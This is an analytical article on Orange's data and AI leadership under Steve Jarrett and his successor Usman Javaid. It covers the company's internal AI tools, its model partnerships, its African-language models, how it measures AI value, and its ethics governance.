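# Orange's data and AI leadership: Steve Jarrett, Usman Javaid and what they have said about AI

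## Who has led data and AI at Orange, and what does the job include?

Orange is a French telecommunications group, formerly France Télécom. It sells mobile, fixed-line and internet services to consumers, and its Orange Business branch sells networks, cloud, security and AI services to companies. At the end of 2025 it had 340 million customers in 26 countries and revenue of 40.4 billion euros, according to a press release from Orange (2026). Of those customers, 34 million are in France and nearly 180 million are in Africa and the Middle East.

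Steve Jarrett, an American product developer, ran data and AI for the Orange group from September 2019 until the summer of 2026, when he left for the AI company Anthropic. Usman Javaid, who came from Orange Business, succeeded him on 1 September 2026. The post is now called Chief AI Officer, a title it did not have when Orange created it.

These executives repeatedly refer to large language models and AI agents. A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a series of actions with software tools, rather than only answer a question. If a customer asks which phone suits a certain budget, a language model can write a reply. An agent could also check the stock and the customer's balance and then place the order, using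 the result of each step to choose the next. Many AI products do less than this. Orange's staff use several language models through an internal tool, Live Intelligence, and have made more than 18,000 assistants with it. These are bundles of prepared prompts and associated data, not full agents, according to TelecomTV's *How Orange is putting AI at the heart of its new strategy* (2026).

### The 2019 reorganisation

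Orange already had a technology division when Jarrett arrived. In March 2018 Orange (2018) announced that Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière would become Chief Technology and Innovation Officer on 2 May. She would manage a new division, Technology and Global Innovation, run the group's research and coordinate its data policy. Orange reorganised this work on 1 July 2019 and presented the result as a new division, Technology and Innovation. It looks more like a rearrangement of the existing division, because Orange still abbreviated it to TGI, the initials of the 2018 name.

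The division gained a department for data and AI, alongside its four other areas: customer equipment and partnerships, product marketing and design, networks, and services. Jégo-Laveissière appointed two directors from 1 September 2019. Karine Dussert-Sarthe, who had worked for the operators SFR and Telstra, took charge of product marketing and design. Jarrett became Senior Vice President of Data and Artificial Intelligence. His department was to define the group's data strategy, help the rest of the company find uses for data and AI, and find ways of making Orange's data valuable outside the company.

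Orange wrote in the announcement that the two directors "joined the executive committee" but did not specify which one. It almost certainly meant the division's own management committee, one level below the group Executive Committee, which runs Orange under its chief executive. The phrase comes straight after the description of the division, and Orange's *2019 Integrated Annual Report* lists all 15 members of the group committee, including Jégo-Laveissière but not Jarrett or Dussert-Sarthe.

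### Jarrett's career before Orange

Orange introduced him as someone with more than 25 years in AI and mobile technology. He had been product manager for "the first mobile browser" at General Magic, a Californian company that made software for early handheld devices, and had worked with Apple on the original iPod. In 2013 he built one of Facebook's first strategic programmes in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. He had also been founding chief executive of three software companies in the United States and Britain.

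Orange cited no outside evidence for any of this, and the claims to have been first, or among the first, closely match Jarrett's own descriptions of his career. Digital TV Europe's *Orange boosts tech and innovation unit with new appointments* mentions Facebook, Apple and the three companies, but it follows Orange's wording too closely to count as independent confirmation.

Jarrett's own account of his iPod work is narrower than Orange's phrase suggests. The blogger Tsai (2020) gathered his and others' recollections of how Apple opened the device to Windows users. Jarrett recalled early work on synchronising the iPod with Windows computers, including a secret software kit that would have let any program do so. According to Jarrett, Steve Jobs then changed his mind, cancelled the kit and had Apple's iTunes program rewritten for Windows. The account is specific and plausible, but it rests on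 Jarrett's memory.

There is slightly more evidence for one of the three companies, MePlease, which let businesses send offers and invitations to people's phones. Jarrett lists himself as its founder. The Fonecast, a mobile-industry news site, reported that the company began in May 2009, had raised £1.3 million and had PizzaExpress and Cineworld among its clients. This matches the founding date and customers he gives. The claims that the Facebook programme was important and among Facebook's first rest on his word, which Orange has repeated.

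### From senior vice president to Chief AI Officer

For about four years, Jarrett kept the title Orange had hired him under. He signed *The challenges of DATA-AI for operators* (Jarrett, 2021) as "SVP Data and AI". He became Chief AI Officer around the end of 2023. Stackforce's *Steve Jarrett* page, which has a copy of his career profile, dates the promotion to December. A copied profile would be weak evidence on its own, but Orange's *Responsible AI*, dated 24 January 2024, already gives his new title.

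Some reports on Jarrett's departure misstate how long he was Chief AI Officer. FW.MEDIA's *ANTHROPIC recrute le patron IA d'ORANGE pour accélérer son développement en Europe* (2026) gives him that title from 2019. Journal du Net's *Anthropic recrute Steve Jarrett, Chief AI Officer d'Orange* (2026) uses the English title in its headline but then describes him in French as director of artificial intelligence since 2019, which is easier to defend because he did run AI from that year.

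The mistake makes it look as though Orange adopted the Chief AI Officer title earlier than it did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a release that Orange Business (2025) describes as the catalyst for public awareness of generative AI. Orange had a head of data and AI three years before that, but didn't have a Chief AI Officer until about a year after it.

Jarrett's promotion seems to have changed his title more than the organisation under him. *Steve Jarrett*, a speaker biography from AI, Data & Analytics Network, describes him as the group's Chief AI Officer and still the leader of its Data and AI Department. Orange's January 2024 page places him "at Orange Innovation", the later name of the technology division. Albrecht (2024), in *Unlocking Everyday Superpowers*, an article for the Paris technology fair VivaTech, calls him Chief AI Officer of Orange Group. Both descriptions fit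 because he worked in one division on behalf of the whole company.

### Who the head of AI reports to

Three people held the post of Chief Technology and Innovation Officer during Jarrett's years at Orange. Jégo-Laveissière, who appointed him, moved after a year to oversee Orange's operations in Europe outside France. Michaël Trabbia, previously chief executive of Orange Belgium, replaced her on 1 September 2020. His brief included the opportunities in AI, data and 5G. His division had become Orange Innovation by the time of a later biography, Cesium's *Michaël Trabbia*.

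Trabbia left to run Orange Wholesale in April 2023. Bruno Zerbib, previously chief technology and digital officer at the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, took over on 1 June, according to Orange's *Bruno Zerbib is appointed Chief Technology & Innovation Officer* (2023). Christel Heydemann, Orange's chief executive, mentioned the spread of artificial intelligence when she welcomed him.

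Zerbib joined the group Executive Committee, which runs the company, when he took the post, as Trabbia had. Jégo-Laveissière was already a member when she became Chief Technology and Innovation Officer in 2018. Zerbib still held the post in June 2026, when Orange announced that Javaid would report directly to him. Jarrett describes the Chief Technology and Innovation Officer as his manager in his profile, and his department's position inside the division also suggests a direct reporting line. The head of AI therefore stayed one level below the Executive Committee, even as the title and the boss changed.

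### What the job includes

Jarrett told the industry association TM Forum that his team was "entirely research PhDs" when he joined Orange. Six years later, he said, it also had "an enormous software engineering team" (*How Orange is realizing value from AI*, 2025).

The starting point is believable. Orange had been doing AI research for many years, in fields including voice recognition, language processing and video encoding, according to Orange's *Steve Jarrett Speaks about Data Democracy at the WebConf 2022* (2022). By then the company saw its problem as getting data and AI into use across the business. Researchers can show that a method works, but a national operator also needs engineers to build and maintain software that runs every day and connects to its billing and customer records. Jarrett gave TM Forum no headcount, so it is unclear how large "enormous" is. Orange counts about 700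 researchers, but that figure covers all the group's research fields.

Research also continued, and one of its products is Easy Talk, a voice service in Orange's Max it app. Customers in Africa and the Middle East use Max it to manage their phone accounts and to access Orange Money, the group's payment service. Easy Talk lets them speak to the app in languages such as Wolof, Lingala and Moroccan Arabic. Jarrett's researchers developed it with Orange's engineering groups in Africa. In an interview with TelecomTV, Jarrett estimated that about 18 million more people could be using Max it if language were not a barrier.

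Data engineering was part of the job from the start. In a 2020 interview, Mobile Europe's *Massive network automation might be years away*, Jarrett explained that a company has to record where its data come from and what has happened to them since, and needs tools that look for anomalies in the data. A software glitch can produce false readings that cause an automated system to respond to a fault that does not exist. In 2025 he told TM Forum that the central team builds the tools and infrastructure, while the operating teams are responsible for the quality, accessibility and freshness of their own data.

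He also chose suppliers, or at least had a large say in the choice. He told Mobile Europe that "a big part of my job" was getting the large partnership decisions right, so that Orange could benefit from what other companies were already investing. Orange had announced one such partnership, with Google Cloud, that July. He argued that Google and its rivals had for years faced the same data problems as telecoms operators, at much greater scale.

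By January 2024, Orange's partnership with Google extended to AI models. Jarrett said he had picked Google's Vertex AI platform because Orange could use it to try models from several developers, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. The two companies were also working on speech recognition, and on systems for AI data and models that Orange could not move to a public cloud in France. FW.MEDIA's list of his responsibilities in 2026 also includes partnerships with OpenAI and Amazon, moving data to the cloud, digital sovereignty projects and staff training. By March 2026, Orange was using 14 AI models, and Jarrett told TelecomTV that his team was constantly reassessing the selection.

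The job also included ethics, a responsibility Jarrett shared with a council of outside experts that has advised Orange on data and AI since 2021. His 2021 article lists four priorities for data and AI: smarter networks, more efficient operations, a better customer experience, and "responsible and sustainable data and AI". TM Forum's account four years later lists the same first three, but the fourth is new revenue. Orange had not dropped responsible AI, which still appears in the department's mission statement and which Jarrett discussed in the same interview. But it had become a condition on how the department pursued its business goals, rather than a goal listed beside them.

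Jarrett told TM Forum that his teams worked for the chief executives of Orange's 26 operating companies and for its enterprise and wholesale businesses. He said he worked with those executives to find where AI could earn or save the most money.

Jarrett did not manage all the AI staff in the group. Orange France has its own deputy director for data, AI and automation, Brice Miranda, and set up its own generative AI programme, according to Microsoft's customer case study *Orange*. On this evidence, the head of AI looks more like an internal supplier and adviser than a manager. Jarrett could offer a national company a tool, but local managers still had to use it. He acknowledged this, crediting results to "good coordination and prioritization" and not to his teams alone.

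### The Chief AI Officer and the group CTO

Orange also has a group Chief Technology Officer, Laurent Leboucher, whose title is easily confused with Zerbib's. Zerbib, as Chief Technology and Innovation Officer, heads the whole innovation division, while Leboucher is responsible for networks. Leboucher has led Orange Innovation Networks since 1 September 2021, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Laurent Leboucher*, a conference biography. MWC Barcelona's *Laurent Leboucher* describes him as managing the experts, researchers and engineers who develop the group's networks.

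Leboucher's job overlaps with the AI job. His brief includes automating network operations and changing how the networks use software and data, and he has a doctorate in computer science and a background in software systems, according to NGMN Alliance's *Laurent Leboucher*. Jarrett's brief included smarter networks, and Jarrett said the two men worked together on using AI to improve network operations.

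The two jobs overlap, for example, when Orange traces a network fault to its cause. The network side has the equipment and the people who run it, and Jarrett's teams brought AI methods for diagnosing faults. Jarrett expected these methods to help repair crews as well as the control centre, because with a better diagnosis Orange knows which kind of technician to send.

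## How did Jarrett say a large company should build AI and measure its value?

Jarrett and the chief executives of Orange's national companies first chose which problem to work on. His teams then looked for software they could license, or open-source software they could adapt. They built their own only when suitable software wasn't available or cost too much. They also tried not to depend on any one developer's models because, as Jarrett told TM Forum, "it's hard to pick winners".

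A company that writes its own software also has to maintain it, and one that trains its own language model has to keep up with developers that specialise in it. Orange therefore took its language models from other companies, including the French developer Mistral, with which Orange (2025) announced a research and product partnership.

When a project worked in one country, Jarrett wanted the other countries to copy it. Orange displays the results on a company-wide dashboard, so the head of a mid-sized national operator can see where other operators are getting value. Jarrett called it an "open marketplace for ideas".

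He also preferred the simplest technology that would do the job, partly for environmental reasons. Some of the best returns came from predictive models, which use past data to estimate what a customer is likely to do. When someone calls customer support, the model shows the human adviser offers that the caller is likely to accept. Jarrett told TM Forum that treating each support call as a chance to sell was proving "very, very useful", and Orange was extending the suggestions to its shops. In Ivory Coast, a contact-centre chatbot uses language models more selectively, and can help a customer choose a phone and pay for it through Orange Money in the same chat.

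### Live Intelligence

Live Intelligence is the main case in which Orange decided to build. In 2023 its employees began using ChatGPT for work, with no safeguards on the data they typed in. Companies call this shadow AI. An employee who pastes a customer's contract into a public chatbot sends it to an outside company, and the employer may never find out. According to Orange's *Live Intelligence*, a page for job applicants, the company chose to offer a secure alternative rather than wait or ban the practice.

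Licensing one was difficult at the time. Orange Business recalls that no enterprise versions of language models existed and that everything ran on the public cloud. This slightly overstates it, since Orange Business itself joined an early trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in September 2023, the month Live Intelligence launched. The trial covered 300 employees at first and later 600. Cost may have mattered as much as availability, since a charge per employee adds up in a workforce of more than 120,000.

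Six people at Orange built the first version of Live Intelligence in a few months, and the team had grown only to ten by the time the tool had 100,000 users. A small team was enough because other companies supplied the language models. Live Intelligence connects employees to these models. An employee signs in with an ordinary company account, types a request and gets an answer from one of the models, under terms that stop the supplier from storing or reusing the data. Each user has a budget of tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers measure and charge for use.

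Jarrett told TelecomTV that Orange's internal tools default to the cheapest and fastest of its 14 models for the subject, though users can pick another. This makes sense for rewriting an email, which doesn't need the strongest model. But someone with a harder question may accept a weak answer without realising they could switch to a better model.

Staff have made more than 18,000 assistants, including one from personnel specialists that drafts job advertisements in 14 steps. A small team looks for duplicates and puts the assistants in a shared library, and central teams turn the most useful into official versions. Orange counts more than 200 of these official versions, and Orange Business about 300.

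The assistants may account for only a small part of the tool's use. Orange records 455,000 uses of them, compared with 25.9 million queries to Live Intelligence in 12 months. The figures may cover different periods, and one use of an assistant may involve several queries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most people type a question without using an assistant.

In 2024 Orange Business launched a version of the tool for French businesses and local authorities, presenting it as a remedy for shadow AI. It had about 100 corporate clients by 2026. In March of that year Orange Business added functions for managing AI agents, according to Smart Customer Service's *Orange Business Extends Live Intelligence and Adds AI Protections*. In November it added a "protected mode" that Orange itself runs on computers in France, as ABC Bourse's *Orange met en avant une IA « de confiance »* (2026) reports.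 Jarrett said an investment that clearly made sense inside Orange was usually a "very compelling" product for Orange Business too. A hundred clients is a respectable start, but without a revenue figure it is weak evidence that the product makes money.

The original reason for building has also weakened, because large AI companies now sell similar products. Cédric Goutard, who manages Live Intelligence, concedes that his team is a hundred times smaller than those working on equivalents at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. He estimates that Live Intelligence covers 80% of what those products offer, and says this is the part that matters most for internal use. Orange still gains control over its data and the freedom to change models, but it has to keep checking whether those advantages are worth the missing 20%.

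### How many people use it

Orange has published many figures for the use of its AI tools, and they do not all count the same thing. Even the 2025 figure of 90,000 people is described in different ways. Orange Business' *Providing Orange Group employees with a secure framework for using generative AI* first describes them as having "tested" the platform and later as "already using" it. A press release carried by AETOSWire describes them as "actively" using it.

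| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Over 10,000 | Individual users since September | Orange |
| 2024 | Over 50,000 | Employees who had tried the tool | Orange Business |
| 2025 | Over 90,000 | Users, variously described | TM Forum, Orange Business |
| About two years after launch | 50,000 a month, 15,000 a day | Regular users | Orange Business |
| March 2026 | Over 100,000 | Anyone who had used it at least once | TelecomTV |
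| June 2026 | Over 90% of 130,000 staff | Users of internal AI tools | FW.MEDIA |

"Tested" is the most believable description of the 90,000. Jarrett said the 100,000 in March 2026 included people who had used the tool only once, and the 90,000 looks like an earlier point in the same running total. Such a total cannot fall, even if people try the tool and give it up.

The monthly and daily figures are more informative. Orange had 124,600 employees in June 2025, so about 40% of them used Live Intelligence in a given month and about 12% on a given day. That is a lot for a two-year-old voluntary tool, but far short of nearly everyone. In March 2026 Jarrett described the monthly and weekly numbers as "healthy" and said they were not public.

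The June 2026 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by Jarrett, which FW.MEDIA reported when he announced his departure. Ninety per cent of 130,000 is 117,000 people, about 17,000 more than Live Intelligence's total three months earlier. Many people may have joined in the spring, but it seems more likely that Jarrett was also counting other tools, since he referred to Orange's internal AI tools in general.

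### Data Democracy and the data mesh

An AI model that picks offers for customers is only as good as the records it uses. Orange's multi-year Data Democracy programme aims to give staff across the company good, documented data. The programme makes the people who generate data responsible for keeping it accurate and recording what it means. Orange's internal tools help manage privacy and decide which data to keep.

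The technical arrangement behind it is Orange's version of a data mesh. In a more traditional set-up, every department sends its data to one central team, which cleans them and answers requests. That team becomes a bottleneck and often doesn't know what a column in another department's database means. In a data mesh, each department maintains its own data in a form the rest of the company can use, while a central team provides the common tools. Jarrett gave the example of a marketing employee who runs a campaign related to network quality. The network department maintains the measurements, and marketing can find them and, for instance, write to households where coverage has improved.

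This arrangement's weakness is that one department does the work and another often gets the benefit. Network engineers gain little from documenting their measurements for marketing, so managers have to insist on it or reward it. Jarrett told TM Forum that Orange was "nowhere near done", and that good data and clear rules would be crucial before it could use AI agents widely.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Meta

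Orange announced agreements with OpenAI and Meta in November 2024. OpenAI gave Orange direct access to its models, with data processed and stored in European data centres, and early access to new models. That agreement also covered Orange's plan to adapt Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech-to-text model, to African languages. The Meta agreement covered only the African-language work, for which Orange would adapt the text model Llama 3.1.

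In an interview for Reuters, Jarrett told Lo Nostro that Orange signed a contract with OpenAI because its models were the most popular and it "made financial sense" to pay the company directly. More than 50,000 Orange employees were using the models. Jarrett said the multi-year contract also let Orange influence OpenAI's plans.

Despite Orange's long contract with the most popular supplier, Live Intelligence continued to offer Mistral and Gemini, which fits Jarrett's wish to avoid dependence on one model family. In August 2025 Orange (2025) announced that it would run two new OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in its own data centres. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computers. Orange planned to use them for sensitive network data and to derive smaller models from them for particular tasks.

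### Fine-tuning for Wolof and Pulaar

The language project relied on fine-tuning. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts words well. Fine-tuning continues the training with a much smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. To teach a text model Wolof, a developer might give it questions with good answers in Wolof. A speech model needs recordings paired with transcripts. Each time the model gets an example wrong, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the model's output closer to the right answer. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch, because the model keeps most of its general abilities.

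The hard part is finding the examples. Orange said that Wolof has 16 million speakers and Pulaar six million, and that no generative AI model understood the regional languages the company was targeting. Semafor's *Orange partners with Meta and OpenAI for African languages AI models* (2024) objected that Orange had not disclosed how it would collect enough data. A Bloomberg report published by TechCentral says the company did not immediately answer a question about this. Jarrett planned to extend the work in 2025 to other languages, including Lingala, Swahili and Bambara.

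Orange released five text models for Wolof in November 2026, two years after the announcement and a few months after Jarrett left. It based them on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than Llama. *Orange releases Wolof AI models built on Alibaba’s Qwen3, not Llama* (Constantin, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said Qwen had offered the best performance for Orange's needs at the time. Jarrett's advice about model families held up well here, because Orange could still switch to a better model after publicly announcing another.

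The release also answered Semafor's question, at least for text. Orange used software to translate public datasets into Wolof and used none of its own corporate data. Machine translation produces many examples cheaply, but a model trained on them can also learn the software's mistakes and stiff phrasing. Wolof speakers therefore checked the training data. They also compared answers from different models without knowing which model had written them, and rated accuracy and naturalness separately. This is a sensible test for the problem, though Orange ran it itself.

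The models have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anyone can use them free for non-commercial work, as Orange had promised, but businesses need a separate agreement. Orange has not released a text model for Pulaar. The spokesperson told Constantin that Pulaar was now part of the company's speech work and remained on the roadmap, behind Moroccan Arabic, Dyula and Mossi. The Wolof models took a long time but did not miss a published deadline. Orange's announcement gave the first half of 2025 as the date when work on the first two languages would begin, though Constantin treats it as the date they were due.

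Orange's work on speech was further along. In March 2026 it showed Easy Talk, the voice service in its Max it app, at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona. Orange's *Mobile World Congress 2026* (2026) describes the service as running on specialised language models. Easy Talk also checks the speaker's identity biometrically for payments. It may be more useful to Orange's customers than the text models because people who cannot read can use it.

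The number of actual users is unclear. Orange (2026) refers to "over 20 million current and potential users", which could be accurate even if very few of them are current users. In March, Jarrett listed Moroccan Arabic among the languages Easy Talk could already speak, but in November the spokesperson said Orange was still working on that language. The service may have had a first version that Orange wanted to improve.

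Orange has also joined other operators, including MTN and Vodacom, in an effort to develop African language models. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's association, announced the effort in October 2025. The partners listed data, computing power, talent and policy as the gaps they had to fill.

### The 300 and 600 million euros

Counts of users and assistants do not show whether AI has made Orange any money. According to *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* (Tomás, 2026), Orange made a similar point in July 2026, when it argued that companies should judge AI by results such as faster fault repair rather than by how much AI activity they can count.

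Orange's headline result was the more than 300 million euros in value it reported from AI in 2025. Its Trust the Future plan sets a target of 600 million by 2028. These sums equal about 0.7% and 1.5% of its 2025 revenue, which is worthwhile but would not transform a company of that size.

Both figures are best read as annual. Orange wrote that it achieved the first "in 2025", and Jarrett had earlier told TM Forum that it was the goal for that year. FW.MEDIA's account of his LinkedIn post refers to 600 million euros of annual gains by 2028. It is less clear how Orange counts recurring savings. If a project cut costs by ten million euros a year from 2024, Orange could count that sum again in 2025, and the total would grow even if new projects added little.

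In a footnote, Orange defines the value in these figures as revenue gained or preserved, plus gross savings in operating costs and investment, "based on identified use cases". Extra revenue is not all profit, because Orange has to pay for what it sells. "Gross" means that Orange has not subtracted the cost of achieving the savings, which would presumably include software licences and engineers. The total could therefore be large even if the profit from AI were modest.

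Adding up the projects one by one can also count the same revenue twice. If one model improves the network, another chooses a good offer, and a customer who was thinking of leaving stays, Orange could credit both projects with that customer's revenue. AI services sold to businesses may also count towards a separate target in the same plan, 500 million euros of additional revenue from business services by 2028, so adding the two targets together would be unwise.

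Orange measures the value of its own AI work, which leaves the results open to question. Jarrett also had a personal interest in them, since value generation was one of the measures by which Orange judged his performance. He told TelecomTV that the AI department had "a thorough methodology to measure it with our finance team" and that every project goes into a dashboard that is "auditable across the company".

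This answer is reasonable but limited. Finance staff have less reason than the AI department to flatter an AI project, and a national chief executive can object if the dashboard shows savings for the local company that never appeared in its accounts. But everyone who can check the figures works for Orange. Outsiders have only the total and a one-sentence definition, so they can't recalculate it.

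"Revenue preserved" is especially hard to check because it depends on what customers would have done without AI. One good way to find out is to withhold the AI treatment from some customers, called a holdout group, and compare them with the rest.

In an invented example, an operator has 100,000 customers whose contracts are about to end. It picks 10,000 at random as a holdout group and treats them as before, while an AI model chooses offers for the other 90,000. A year later, 10% of the holdout group have left, compared with 8% of the others. The offers have therefore kept about 1,800 customers, or 2% of 90,000. If each brings in 200 euros a year, the operator has kept 360,000 euros of annual revenue. If 20,000 customers accepted an offer and stayed, an operator without a holdout group might credit AI with keeping all of them and report four million euros, although most would have stayed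 anyway.

Jarrett's department may have worked this way. TelcoTitans' *Orange’s AI supremo Steve Jarrett*, an interview about how Orange would achieve and validate its gains, lists holdout groups among its themes. The interview probably covered them, then, but the listing doesn't show how much of the 300 million euros Orange tested this way.

Holdout groups work better for customer offers than for Live Intelligence, which Orange opened to its whole staff. For that tool, Orange relies on a December 2025 survey in which staff reported saving three hours a week each. If 50,000 monthly users each saved that much over 45 working weeks, the total would be 6.75 million hours. At an assumed cost of 40 euros an hour, that is 270 million euros, nearly all the value reported for 2025. It therefore matters a great deal whether Orange counts these hours. By its own definition, it should count them only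 where they reduced actual spending, for example on overtime or outside contractors.

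## What did Orange's AI leaders mean by responsible AI, and what checks stood behind it?

In an interview that Orange published on 24 January 2024, Jarrett said the company could use AI on one condition, that it did so responsibly. For him, that meant limiting bias and protecting data as immediate priorities. It also meant guarding against hallucinations, the false answers that a language model can give in a convincing tone. Orange also had to comply with the law, limit the environmental impact and make sure that people "stay in control".

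These aims need different safeguards. A biased model puts some groups at a disadvantage, often because of patterns in its training data. A company can look for bias by comparing the model's results across groups, but this won't prevent a leak of customer records or save electricity. Orange could therefore do well on one aim and badly on another, which makes any general claim to responsible AI hard to judge.

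Jarrett had used stronger language in a statement for GSMA's *Governance model for ethical AI*, calling AI ethics "not negotiable" and the foundation of Orange's AI strategy. The statement is undated, but it probably comes from before 2024 because he signed it as senior vice president.

In April 2024 he told Albrecht that Orange's guidelines on generative AI guarded against false answers by requiring an employee to review every important suggestion from an AI system. In *AI*, a signed article probably written around the end of 2024, his manager, Zerbib, called for robust testing before any wide use.

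The two checks work best together, because testing finds the common errors and leaves the rarer ones to the employee. The employee's check is the weaker one, because hallucinations look right and someone who has just read fifty good answers may not check the next one carefully. Someone also has to decide which suggestions are important.

### Using no more AI than a problem needs

Jarrett also told Albrecht that responsible AI meant using the most powerful models only when other techniques were not good enough. He said simpler tools are faster, cheaper and easier to explain, and use less energy. In his 2025 interview with TM Forum, he said, "If you don't need to use machine learning for a problem, don't."

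His example was the Ivory Coast chatbot that helps customers choose and pay for a phone. Many questions customers ask a phone company, such as what their account balance is, have exact answers in a database, so software only has to recognise the question and look up the answer. A script that explains which of several phones suits a person's needs and budget is much harder to write, and a language model is useful for that.

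Jarrett was open about the financial motive. He described the approach as "both out of philosophy and of necessity" and said it worked very well in emerging markets, where Orange had less money to spend and the power supply was very different from France's. If a customer spends three euros a month and has two chats with a language model, each costing five cents, the chats use up more than 3% of the revenue from that customer.

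The chatbot is weak evidence of how much Orange would pay for its principles, because the option that fit them also cost less. A case where the cleaner option cost more would be a better test, but Jarrett did not give one.

The rule also fits awkwardly with some of what Orange promotes. In November 2025 Orange Business introduced an AI agent that makes PowerPoint presentations, and it produced 20,000 in two months. In Blackman's *We have some muscle* (2026), Miguel Alvarez, chief data and AI officer of Orange Business, gave that figure as a sign of success. The agent presumably saved hours of work on some of those presentations, but it is hard to believe that all 20,000 needed it.

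Orange Business' *Promoting access to responsible digital solutions* describes a carbon calculator for its generative AI products and a "frugal AI" method that uses smaller datasets and more efficient algorithms. Zerbib also pointed to savings from AI, such as a 12% cut in the energy used by Orange's routers on international links. Whether AI reduces Orange's emissions overall depends on how all such savings compare with the energy its AI systems use.

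### Supervising AI agents

Agents make human control harder because they can act before anyone has read their output. Jarrett told TM Forum that people should stay in the decision-making loop and that companies needed to monitor agents "so they don't overspend, and they don't make mistakes". An agent can overspend because it may call a paid model many times during one task. If it gets stuck and keeps retrying, the bill grows until a person or a preset limit stops it.

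Software developers were the first group at Orange to use agents widely. Jarrett thought this made sense because programmers know how to manage and monitor them. He used agents himself to explain his teams' source code to him, which is fairly safe because a wrong explanation does not change the code. He expected agents to spread to other jobs but saw "lots of complexity there". He said companies were at "the crawling stage" of managing agents at massive scale, and he expected the change to take several years.

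The problem he described remains, even though models have improved a great deal since that interview. According to TelcoTitans, he still named developing and managing agents among his main challenges in 2026, along with culture and data governance. Alvarez argued in April 2026 that model capability was no longer what held companies back. More than half his team's time went on data, including its quality, security and legal compliance.

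Philippe Ensarguet, Orange's vice president of software engineering, was similarly cautious. In TelecomTV's *Agentic AI “not even a teenager”*, he described agentic AI as very far from adulthood. In TM Forum's *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI*, he stressed observability, meaning that engineers can see what each part of a system is doing.

Orange Business applies this caution to network configuration changes by having an AI system do the early work and people do the rest. Alvarez explained that the network has to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. An agent that got 99 out of 100 changes right would make ten mistakes in every thousand, and one of them could use up the whole five minutes.

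Alvarez said Orange Business works this way "today", while the industry tries to make AI reliable enough for networks to run largely by themselves. Jarrett gave no such end point. The difference will matter as agents improve, because a person who approves every change has much more control than one who watches a screen and steps in when something goes wrong, even though companies can describe both as keeping a human in the loop.

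Alvarez also told Blackman that market pressure to adopt AI very fast "introduces systemic risk", and that Orange Business kept its early tests separate from what it released widely.

### The Data and AI Ethics Council

Orange created its Data and AI Ethics Council in March 2021, when Jarrett had been in his job for about 18 months. Stéphane Richard, then Orange's chairman and chief executive, chaired the council, according to Capacity Media's *Orange names 11 members of data and AI Ethics Council*. Its 11 members came from outside the company and included lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers.

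Employees, customer representatives and people outside Orange can ask the council to study a case. Orange gave the example of software that analyses network data to find out why a customer's video service has failed, but that might also expose what the customer watches. The council sends its recommendation to the group Executive Committee for approval. The council can also give opinions on future uses of AI.

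The council therefore advises the executives, who make the decisions, and it cannot stop a project by itself. Orange has not said that the committee must follow the council's advice or publicly explain rejecting it. This arrangement is common for corporate ethics bodies and keeps responsibility with the people who run the company.

The council's membership has hardly changed. In February 2026, Orange's *Ethical AI, our signature* listed 11 members, ten of whom were founding members, including the roboticist Raja Chatila and the physicist Etienne Klein. Sasha Rubel, an expert in responsible AI, had left, and Anne Bouverot had joined. The council seems to have had a vacancy in between, because its manager, Roxane Adle-Aiguier, counted ten members in an early 2025 interview, Orange's *Data and AI Ethics Council* (2025).

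Bouverot chairs the board of the École Normale Supérieure, a leading French university. She used to run the GSMA, so she knows the mobile industry well but is less of an outsider to it than the academics. The other ten have advised Orange for more than five years, so they have presumably learned a lot about how it works, though long service can also make advisers less willing to challenge a company.

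The choice of chair raises a more serious question about the council's independence. Its members came from outside Orange, but by November 2022 Michaël Trabbia was chairing it "by delegation", according to Orange. As Chief Technology and Innovation Officer, Trabbia was Jarrett's boss and headed the division that developed much of Orange's AI, so he had a direct interest in the company's AI projects.

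Trabbia left that post in April 2023, and it is unclear who chairs the council now. Zerbib may have become chair when taking over the post, but Orange's 2026 list of members does not name a chair. The Ethics Council is separate from the Scientific Council that Orange announced in November 2026, which advises on research, as ABC Bourse reported.

### The Charter and the people who apply it

The council's main product is the Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Charter, which Orange (2022) published on 15 November 2022. It commits the whole group to six principles:

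- contribute to environmental and social wellbeing
- respect people's autonomy and keep AI under human supervision
- respect equality, diversity and non-discrimination
- protect privacy and govern data carefully
- meet each system's particular needs for resilience and security
- explain what AI is for, and make clear who is responsible for it

Most of Jarrett's later concerns match one of the Charter's six principles. The exception is false answers, which none of the six mentions directly. Orange released the Charter in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it wrote the principles before most of its staff had used such a chatbot. The rule that employees review important suggestions partly addressed the risk of false answers.

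The council also doesn't handle legal compliance. An earlier description of its mission, Orange's *Data and AI Ethics Council*, excludes "regulatory obligations". Jarrett told Albrecht that Orange reviewed each project within its own country for ethics, environmental impact and compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Ethics representatives in each country put the group's guidelines and methods into practice. These representatives matter because 11 part-time advisers could not examine every AI project in 26 countries. The central staff produce guidance and training, and add AI ethics clauses to supplier contracts. Orange says it had trained more than 81,000 employees in data and AI by 2025.

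Orange Business has a separate review process. Its Responsible AI Design Authority, a group of specialists from several fields, rates each project's risk by how it could affect individuals, society and critical sectors. A Responsible AI Committee decides the harder questions about deployment and accountability. Orange Business says it also has ways for people to intervene when a system behaves abnormally or raises an ethical dilemma.

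On paper this is a stronger check than the council, because the committee makes decisions and the review covers every project. But the reviewers work for Orange Business, which wants to sell the products they review.

### Does Orange follow its own Charter?

Orange claims that it develops "100%" of its new AI solutions according to the Charter's principles. This cannot be checked from the public record, which contains no council opinion on a particular project, no example of a project that Orange refused or abandoned on ethical grounds, and no outside audit of compliance with the Charter.

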